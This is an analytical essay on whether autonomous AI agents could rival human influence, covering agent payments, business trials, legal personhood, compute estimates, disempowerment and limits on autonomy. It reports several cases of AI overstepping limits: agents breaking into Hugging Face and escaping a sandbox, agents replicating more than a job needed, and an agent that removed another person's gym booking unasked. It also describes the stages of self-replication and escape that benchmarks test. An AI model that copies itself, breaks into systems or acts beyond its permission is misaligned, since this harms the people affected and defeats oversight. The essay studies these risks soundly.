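An agent that hires builders needs money to pay them, computers to run on while they work, and a legal name to put on the contracts. The four conditions include none of these, though Yang and Zhai describe survival-driven agents as having their own resources and competing with people for computing power. They expect most agents, however, to be assets whose owners control their energy supply, maintenance and final shutdown.

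An agent can have a resource because somebody grants it or because the agent steals it. Whoever grants a resource can usually take it back, so the influence it gives the agent depends partly on the grantor's continued consent.

### Bank accounts and identity checks

For much of 2025, payment companies were building ways for agents to spend money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, relies on "mandates", digital records that the user signs cryptographically. A mandate can set out what the agent may buy and for how much, and a merchant can check it before accepting the order. Visa and Mastercard launched schemes that help merchants tell an approved agent from an unknown program. In all of these, the account belongs to a person or a company, and the agent is only authorized to use it.

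Banks must verify their customers' identities, and for a company, US rules generally require the name of a real person who controls it. An agent has no passport, so it can't pass these checks honestly, but it can use an account someone else has opened. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes Pion, a platform from Andon Labs, which helped with Anthropic's office shop. Pion gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking so they can run a whole business.

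An agent could also get money by fraud or by taking over someone's account. Cryptocurrency makes this easier because any person or program with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. The agent would still have to find builders and landlords who accept cryptocurrency and don't ask who is paying.

### Agents in business

Earning money has proved much harder for agents than spending it. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a shop, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to run vending machines.

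The second phase went better. Claudius got newer models and customer-management software, the business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic says loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that people could still manipulate the agent and that it had legal problems. Office vending is also one of the easiest kinds of retail. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that customers could request products over the office chat system.

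Andon Labs then tried businesses that had to attract strangers. In spring 2026, Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Mona hired two baristas and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months.

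Day-to-day operations went worse. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered the bread too late, and the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. One of Andon's staff blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When an old order no longer fitted in the window, Mona had no record of placing it.

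*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that Mona lost 93.8% of its starting 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) in under three months. Some of this presumably went to setup costs. But by November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

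Luna, a Claude-based agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, had spent $40,000 of its $100,000 by September. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, says Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed and carried it out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that the staff legally work for Andon Labs. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Luna therefore has less influence than the title of manager suggests, though the worker might have kept the job if Luna had recommended another warning.

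In the most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the best models available (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) had to think up businesses and run them for real. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses, each with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. People couldn't help. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages to find customers, and they had to offer something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

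All 15 businesses lost money. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Exhibit Volume sold nothing and lost $18. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, which is worse than if it had done nothing. Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge a business, and most human founders would also have lost money by then. Still, the result fits an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, in which an agent had 24 hours to expand a small phone app. The agent made useful changes to the code and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app grew from 61 to 66 users and earned no revenue.

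Agents do better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test where a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, with suppliers who may try to cheat it. In a version where three models competed on the same street, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year without competition.

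Current agents can do most of the separate tasks in a business, such as writing an advertisement or filing a permit, but are poor at judging what people will buy, a pattern similar to METR's results on research. This could change quickly, as it did between the two phases of Project Vend. For now, an agent with real money most likely got it from its principal.

### Whose name is on the contract

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, which held its businesses back. Accepting such terms usually makes a contract, and the law is fairly clear about who is bound by it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed it. The contract binds whoever uses the program. When Rufus buys dumbbells, the shopper owes the money. An agent can make contracts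 for its principal, but it can't own property, owe a debt or sue anyone itself.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing company law offers a four-step way round this.

1. A person sets up a limited liability company and becomes its only member, the term for an owner of such a company.
2. The company's operating agreement commits it to do whatever a certain program decides.
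3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The person leaves, and the agreement provides for the company to continue without any members.

The company is a legal person, so it can own a warehouse and sign a lease. The program makes the company's decisions, and no owner is left to overrule them.

The fourth step is the weakest. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override this rule, while the lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued courts wouldn't allow it. The company would also have trouble opening a bank account, since it couldn't name a person who controlled it. A simpler arrangement that avoids both problems is for a human owner to stay on and sign everything the agent proposes without reading it. This is legal now, and an agent with a willing or inattentive owner would gain little from Bayern's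 scheme.

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep AI from becoming a legal person, and four states have enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's bill passed 26–6 in the Senate and 93–2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator proposed a law in September that would deny AI personhood and prevent its use as a shield from criminal liability.

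Some bills go further and rule on consciousness. The Ohio General Assembly's House Bill 469 declares AI systems "nonsentient entities", and the summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* has similar wording. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the Ohio bill's sponsor, when asked how he could be sure, answered that humans bear God's image. Ohio is unlikely to pass any AI rules this year (Trau, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). Consciousness doesn't affect how much an agent can buy, so only the bills' provisions on property and office matter for its influence.

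AI Frontiers notes that the bans have little immediate effect, because AI systems don't currently have legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising such rights later. The bans also don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a company, so Bayern's argument still applies. Some of the newer bills would bar AI from holding corporate office, but a human officer could still approve everything an agent proposed.

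The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued for giving advanced agents limited rights, such as the right to own property. A court could then fine an agent or bar it from buying computing power, even if no human was at fault for what it did. The threat of these penalties would give the agent a reason to obey the law, but only if it plans ahead, cares about keeping its property and can't easily hide it. Nobody has tested whether legal penalties would affect how an AI agent behaves.

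The case against AI personhood is that property rights would let an agent build up wealth that no human could reclaim. AI Frontiers also warns that if each copy of an agent counted as a person with a vote, a company could create a million voters. It suggests narrow bans, for example on AI voting or on access to bank accounts, instead of a general rule. Personhood needn't make an agent independent. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, the lawyer Katherine Forrest notes that one legal person can own another, as a parent company owns a subsidiary.

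The bans therefore restrict an agent most when it operates openly and has no human backer. An agent with a backer can use the backer's name, and one that steals is already breaking the law.

### How many copies a chip can run

The number of agents that a data centre can run depends on how much text each one processes. Models take in and produce text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. The calculation is:

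number of agents = chips × tokens per chip per day / tokens per agent per day

The agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial took in 320.7 million tokens in 24 hours, or about 284,000 for each of its 1,129 tool calls. The count is so high because a scaffold typically resends the model its working history at every step. The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full figures in early 2025 that show how many tokens each chip handled for its chatbot service. In one day, an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion.

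608 billion / 1,814 ≈ 335 million tokens per chip per day

335 million / 320.7 million ≈ 1.05 agents per chip

So a busy agent needs roughly one chip, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The best models of late 2026 are probably larger than DeepSeek's and need more computing per token. But newer chips are faster, and software can reuse most of the work on text that a model has already processed. A shopping assistant that is idle for most of the day would need only a small fraction of a chip.

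Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. An H100 is similar to an H800, so at one agent per chip, that much computing power would run about 15 million busy agents. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 66 million people with ordinary jobs, or about 2% of the world's workers. In practice, much of this capacity is used to train new models or answer chatbot users.

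Agents also work faster than people. DeepSeek's service produced 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, or around 900 words a minute, compared with 80 for a good typist.

Computing costs money, so the number of agents that can pay for themselves depends on what they earn. At $2 an hour, a typical rent for an H100 in 2025, an agent with its own chip costs $48 a day. If *R* is an agent's earnings after other expenses, divided by its computing costs, then *n* agents earn enough to run *R* × *n* agents. With an *R* of 1.1, a group that spent all of this money on running copies each week would grow 2.6-fold in ten weeks, and with an *R* of 0.5, it would shrink by half every week. Every business in Andon's latest trial lost money, so none could have paid for an extra copy. Agents have multiplied because people and companies pay for them in exchange for their work.

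### Copying without permission

An agent that couldn't pay for computing power might steal it. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The institute tested four stages separately, in controlled settings: getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on a new machine, and staying in operation.

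The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest versions. Models could rent computers and copy poorly protected weights, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. By December 2025, the institute was reporting success rates above 60% for two leading models, but it still thought an attempt outside the laboratory was unlikely to work.

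Counting a model as successful if any of ten attempts works overstates the danger when a failed attempt would raise the alarm. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The four stages also have to succeed in sequence. If each succeeded 60% of the time independently, the whole chain would succeed only 13% of the time.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades models separately on making a working copy of themselves and on whether copying persists across different computers. The distinction matters because a copy that an administrator deletes within hours has hardly any influence.

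Both tests measure what a model can do when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead tests whether agents copy themselves unasked. The researchers gave agents ordinary jobs on a cluster of servers, such as keeping a service running under heavy load, and never mentioned replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) used a similar set-up and found that more than half of 21 models showed a marked tendency to replicate uncontrollably under such pressure.

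This is less alarming than it sounds, because a competent engineer would also add another copy of an overloaded service, and the agents had permission to use the servers these copies ran on. In some cases an agent made more copies than the job needed, which is troubling because it shows poor restraint, but it is much less serious than an escape.

The 2025 results are also out of date. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there has been little doubt that agents can enter other people's systems. But most agents don't hold their own weights, which stay in the developer's data centre. An agent that copied its scaffold and notes to a thousand stolen machines would still depend on that data centre, and the developer could cut off its access. To be free of the developer, the agent would have to steal the weights or switch to a model that anyone can download. Switching is easy,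 but it would probably make the agent less capable.

### A supply of chips, power and repairs

A copy of an AI agent on a stolen server still depends on people to pay the electricity bill, replace failed parts and run the power station. They do this for their own reasons, and the copy benefits as long as nobody notices it. Self-sufficiency would mean that the computers kept running without human labour.

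The power supply or cooling might fail before the chips. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% would have failed in a year at that rate, and half would still have worked after seven years. A gas-fired power station would stop much sooner without fuel. Solar panels and batteries would keep the chips running longer, until the cooling pumps wore out.

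To last beyond that, agents would need to make new chips. The most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Those factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has about 5,000 suppliers. Robots that built robots could supply the labour, but agents would also need the know-how of all these firms, some of it unwritten. In late 2026, no group of agents was anywhere near being able to do this.

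People could therefore still cut off any group of agents by refusing to supply it. But they would have to agree to do so and know which machines to turn off, which gets harder as more of the economy runs on the same data centres.

### What ten thousand copies are worth

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or a year's work for 440 people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a head start that those hours don't include.

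Ten thousand copies are rarely as useful as 10,000 separate experts, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a city asks *n* copies to estimate the cost of a bridge and takes the average. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average is then as accurate as one from this many independent estimators:

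effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

However many copies the city uses, the effective number of independent opinions never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the copies' opinions. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 copies to 10,000 adds less than one independent opinion.

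The same formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the speed-up from dividing a job if ρ is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. If 1% of a project can't be divided, 10,000 agents finish it only 99 times as fast as one.

Mathematics suits large groups of agents because software can check proofs, so wrong attempts do little harm and one success is enough. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent one in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem, the group would succeed 63% of the time. If they all had the same ideas, the group would succeed no more often than one agent. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts by the same AI usually all succeed or all fail, which suggests that real groups can be closer to the second case. Developers can make the agents less alike by giving them different instructions or using several models. Bridge estimates and business plans have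 no equivalent of a proof checker, so errors that the agents share are likely to go uncorrected.

Different models don't automatically cooperate either. In the simulated vending contest, the competing models discussed prices by email under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

However, similarity can increase agents' influence. Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents each lean slightly toward one of two suppliers. If their leanings are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about 100 times that of a single agent. If their leanings have a correlation of 0.1, the imbalance is about 3,200 times that of a single agent. The correlation that makes 10,000 copies no better than ten advisers therefore gives them over 30 times as much effect on the market as independent agents would have, even if none of them intends it. A developer that noticed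 the bias could correct all 10,000 with one update if it still controlled the model they used.

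## Whether the four conditions are enough, and whether all are needed

Agents can have considerable influence without meeting all four conditions. For example, ten thousand AI purchasing agents can shift a market without bodies or aims of their own. Premise 3 is the separate claim that agents meeting all four conditions will rival or exceed human influence.

Yang and Zhai support this with two of their principles. Principle V is that people and AI agents share one physical world and influence each other, for example when agents help grow food or teach children. Principle VI is that agents can cooperate or compete with one another and with people. A shepherd and a sheepdog also influence each other and cooperate, so we can't tell from either principle whose influence is greater.

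Just before claiming that these conditions could raise agents' influence to rival or exceed that of humans, Yang and Zhai write that current models already surpass the average person in many domains. Under Principle VIII, they expect agents to improve much faster than people can. But they think people are unlikely to give agents full autonomy in roles such as judge or government official, because people fear losing oversight. If so, agents would lack authority in the jobs where it brings the most influence.

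### An ordinary adult meets all four conditions

A bus driver has a body, works without step-by-step direction, learns from experience and chooses what to aim for in life, but has very little effect on the world as a whole. Meeting all four conditions therefore can't be enough for great influence.

Yang and Zhai could reply that the driver's influence is human influence, and that an agent with the same four properties would match it. This is plausible but not certain, because the driver also has a bank account, a vote and a legal name, which an agent has to borrow from someone or do without. At most, the four conditions support the claim that one agent could have as much influence as one person.

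A prime minister has more influence than a bus driver because civil servants, soldiers and courts carry out the government's decisions, not because the prime minister meets the four conditions any better. Agents would likewise need something extra to exceed human influence, such as great numbers, speed, skill or resources.

Numbers alone would have to grow a great deal. At one busy agent per chip, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied as many working hours as 66 million people, compared with a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. Matching the whole workforce's hours would take this many doublings:

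log₂(3,600 / 66) ≈ 5.8

At seven months per doubling, that would take about 40 months, until spring 2029, if every chip ran agents and chip production kept pace. Faster or more skilled agents would match the workforce's output sooner. But matching its output wouldn't by itself give agents as much influence. In an army, for example, generals make most of the choices that decide a war, even though soldiers do most of the work.

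### Removing one condition at a time

If some of the conditions are unnecessary, we should find things that lack them and still have great influence. We can check this with three examples, using the bus driver for comparison.

| Case | Embodiment | Autonomy | Self-updating | Independent decisions | How people can end its influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a billion users | No | Hardly any | No | No | Stop using it, or change the model |
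| Trading program | No | Yes, for one task | No | No | Halt trading |
| Corporation | Only through its staff and machines | Yes | Yes, through its staff | Yes, through its board | Strikes, boycotts, courts and new laws |
| Bus driver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | There is little to end |

The chatbot's influence comes from scale. One persuasive conversation has a modest effect that mostly fades within months, but if a chatbot changed one purchase a year for each of a billion users, it would redirect a billion purchases a year.

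The trading program had no body, no capacity to learn and no goals of its own, but because it acted quickly in an important market, it had more effect on that market for a few minutes than almost any person. On 6 May 2010, an American investment firm used the program to sell stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. According to US regulators, high-speed traders passed the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The price fell by more than 5% in about five minutes. The exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

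A corporation has no body and acts only through its employees, yet a large one can build a railway or close a town's only factory. The comparison with an AI agent is imperfect because people make all of a corporation's decisions, and any of them can object.

None of the four conditions is strictly necessary, but an agent that lacks any of them still depends on the workers it hires, the users who act on its advice, the engineers who update it or the principal who sets its aims.

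The four conditions seem to matter more for how hard it would be to take away AI agents' influence than for how much influence the agents can have.

### Why capability may not become power

People might also keep control of agents that meet all four conditions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound changes, but over decades. Their argument has five main steps.

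1. AI affects society when people use it, which happens well after a laboratory improves it. Companies first have to build products, and then users and organisations have to change how they work.
2. Each of these stages takes time, especially where mistakes are costly.
3. Capability is different from power, the ability to modify one's environment. A very capable system can still have little power.
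4. People can limit an AI system's power without approving its every action.
5. Badly controlled AI is usually bad for business, and regulators can step in where it isn't.

They conclude that people and organisations will keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025.

Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity's effect on productivity was still hard to find, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. They also describe a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

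Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a person should approve everything an AI does, because they expect that the person would start approving actions without checking them, or that the business would lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic halts like the ones regulators introduced after the 2010 crash, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

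A Google project illustrates the point about specification. In May 2026, Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In the newsletter where Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) develop their framework, Kapoor and colleagues noted that this prompt was thousands of lines long. They accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods. But Google didn't disclose how much human effort the prompt took, so it isn't clear how much of the work had moved from writing code to describing it.

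### The case against slow diffusion

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. A hospital might spend years assessing a sepsis tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that having access to AI is different from relying on it. They cite a survey in which about 12% of American doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently counted different things, and both are now old. Neither figure measures whether doctors let the chatbot decide, which matters more for the question of influence.

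The AI Futures Project's other main objection is harder to answer. The project expects AI's most important effects to come through AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face few of the barriers that slow hospitals. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests laboratories are already using AI to good effect. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

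On laboratories, they answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A drug that a model invents in an afternoon still has to go through clinical trials. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise defends the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. This is a large exception here, because Yang and Zhai's claim is about agents that update themselves.

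### What happened in 2026

The economy still looked fairly normal in the spring. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) discusses whether the essay was right. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson accepts their argument about jobs, since US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) reports that a speaker at a meeting of historians in November called the way people were adopting generative AI so normal as to be boring, though this was an impression rather than a measurement.

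Slow early effects would be compatible with either view. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is a normal technology. National statistics can also miss early changes, such as when a firm stops hiring junior staff without laying anyone off.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This agrees with METR's finding that models are weakest where success is hard to define. The result describes the agents of mid-2026, however, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

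The attack on Hugging Face in July is the hardest evidence for the normal-technology view to explain, because slow adoption protects people only from agents that someone has to adopt. Two months earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed out that a human attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change how it works. The same is true of an agent that breaks into a system by itself.

The attack also weakens one of the essay's reassurances. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did behave badly in a supposedly low-stakes setting, but by then they had already got into a real company's databases. The attack does support Narayanan and Kapoor's call for strong defences throughout society, which they make because they doubt that developers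 can make models reliably harmless.

### How people could lose influence to obedient agents

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that organisations will keep needing people, if only to specify and supervise the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen if that need disappeared. Its argument has six premises.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's wishes fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
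2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They do so deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems spread from one system to another, as when a company spends its profits on changing the law.
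6. If all the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

This could happen even if every agent followed its instructions perfectly. A government that depends on income tax and human soldiers has practical reasons to educate its people and keep them reasonably content. If taxes on AI companies funded the government and robots guarded its borders, it could ignore a general strike.

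The argument about culture is similar. Harmful beliefs have always needed human followers, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern spreading through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. People wrote about it online, their posts entered later models' training data, and a few lines of text could then make even another company's model behave like Sydney.

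People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Suppose that an economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000 while workers' share falls from 60% to 10%:

- Workers' income before: 0.60 × 100 = 60
- Workers' income after: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100

Workers can buy two thirds more than before, but their spending now directs a much smaller share of the economy. In the worse case, called absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

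### Would people really lose control?

The calculation leaves out who receives the other 90% of income. If people own the AI companies, they receive the profits, and the economy still serves human wishes, although mostly those of shareholders. This would be a great loss for most people but not for humanity as a whole.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that power could become concentrated in this way, but they think much of it could effectively pass to AI systems, because the systems' work would be too fast and complex for owners to oversee. That reply loses some of what makes the argument distinctive, because it assumes that the agents stop following their owners' wishes closely. A better reply is that competition limits what owners can choose. An owner who preferred to keep human staff might go bankrupt, just as a fisherman who wants to save the fish can't do so while everyone else keeps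 fishing. The owners together could therefore produce an outcome that none of them wanted, even if each owner's agents were completely loyal.

People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each possible remedy is under pressure too. For example, voters could ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would have more and more money to spend on lobbying and persuasion.

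Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this too mechanical. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict that such changes would provoke. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore thinks that the approach of very advanced AI alone could cause a sudden upheaval in society, which he calls a "social singularity".

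The state laws against AI personhood give Jedlička some support, since legislators acted before any AI system had legal rights to lose. But banning something that nobody has yet is much easier than giving up a technology that brings in half of a government's revenue would be. He also does not promise that the opponents of AI would win, or that the conflict would be less damaging than a gradual decline.

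People have the most leverage to resist before AI replaces them, because strikes work when employers need workers. But rights may outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one after oil made the state rich. Norway is only a partial test, because the state still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models the relationship between people and AI mathematically and assumes that governance stabilises it. In the simulations, suitable governance lets people and AI benefit each other with hardly any domination, while too little or too much can lead to domination or other bad outcomes. Because the stabilising effect is assumed, the simulations can't show whether real institutions would produce it.

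The labour-market figures from early 2026 are evidence that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe had not gone far, at least in the United States. Their account predicts that workers' share of national income will fall well below 60% and that governments will come to depend less on taxing wages. Anyone can check both predictions in public statistics. If AI did most office work for a decade and neither happened, premise 3 of their argument would look doubtful.

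### Which kind of rivalry each argument supports

The four conditions make it plausible that a single agent could have as much influence as a person in the same job. Narayanan and Kapoor have no reason to deny this, since an agent can match an employee's effect on a business while remaining under its control.

Whether all the agents in a domain could together rival all the people in it depends on the domain. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest in medicine and law, where errors have serious consequences and regulators are active. It is weakest in software, where companies can adopt a new agent within days. Agents in software could come to rival people through numbers, speed and wider authority, without needing bodies.

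Rivalling humanity as a whole is much harder, and the four conditions aren't enough for it by themselves. One route is for very capable agents to seize power, which would require independent decisions and a good chance of success. The other is gradual disempowerment, in which, unlike in Yang and Zhai's forecast, agents can overtake people partly because people's own influence falls. This second route requires agents that can work alone, and robots wherever the economy or the state still depends on human physical labour. But it could happen even if no agent ever chose its own goals or changed its own code.

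## Proposals to withhold or limit one of the conditions

Refusing to build certain agents, or limiting what agents may do, would make both a seizure of power and gradual disempowerment harder. Premise 4 is that competition makes such restraint unlikely. Yang and Zhai write that "expecting restraint may be unrealistic", and they treat this as a reason for strong governance. They also want legislators to limit how far AI replaces people in essential institutions, which would itself be a form of restraint. The premise is therefore most plausible as a claim about competitors acting alone. Whether it also holds for binding rules depends on how much people lose by following them, who loses it and whether a rival can ignore the rules.

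### Autonomy: agents that write and run their own code

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose not building the most autonomous agents. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in 2026.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" grades systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two branches of the program, picks which function to run and with what inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, the model writes new code and runs it. Below the top level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, stop an agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that can write its own functions may find a way around such limits.

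Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks of AI agents for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for disabled users, but the risks to safety, security and privacy grow too. They found no clear benefit in giving agents the highest level of autonomy.

Coding agents now routinely write and run code, which complicates any ban on agents that do so. Mitchell and colleagues' definition covers only code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent in a sealed test environment might not count. That exemption would work only if the environment stayed sealed, and OpenAI's agents escaped theirs. A ban on all agents that run their own code would take a useful product away from millions of people, and developers in other countries could go on selling it. Sealing the environments better would sacrifice much less, and companies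 have their own reasons to do it.

Such a ban also wouldn't prevent every unwanted action. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an ABC News report about an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the list. The user hadn't asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but it couldn't. An agent that could only send ready-made requests to the booking system might have done the same.

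### Autonomy combined with generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would allow AI that is autonomous, general or highly intelligent, or even two of these, but not all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He would allow a self-driving car that is autonomous and skilled because it is narrow, and a chatbot that is general and skilled if it is passive. Of the three properties, only autonomy is among Yang and Zhai's conditions, but he would also forbid AI that can improve itself autonomously.

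One of Aguirre's tools is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even when it wasn't at fault. Systems that lack one of the three properties would face only ordinary liability. In the earlier example, a $2 check catches half the errors of an agent that errs once in a hundred actions. If each error costs the business $200 and outsiders $9,800, the check prevents an average loss of $1 to the business but $50 overall. The business therefore has a financial reason to keep the check only if it is also liable for outsiders' losses. Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Aguirre would add personal criminal liability in some cases and let judges order a halt.

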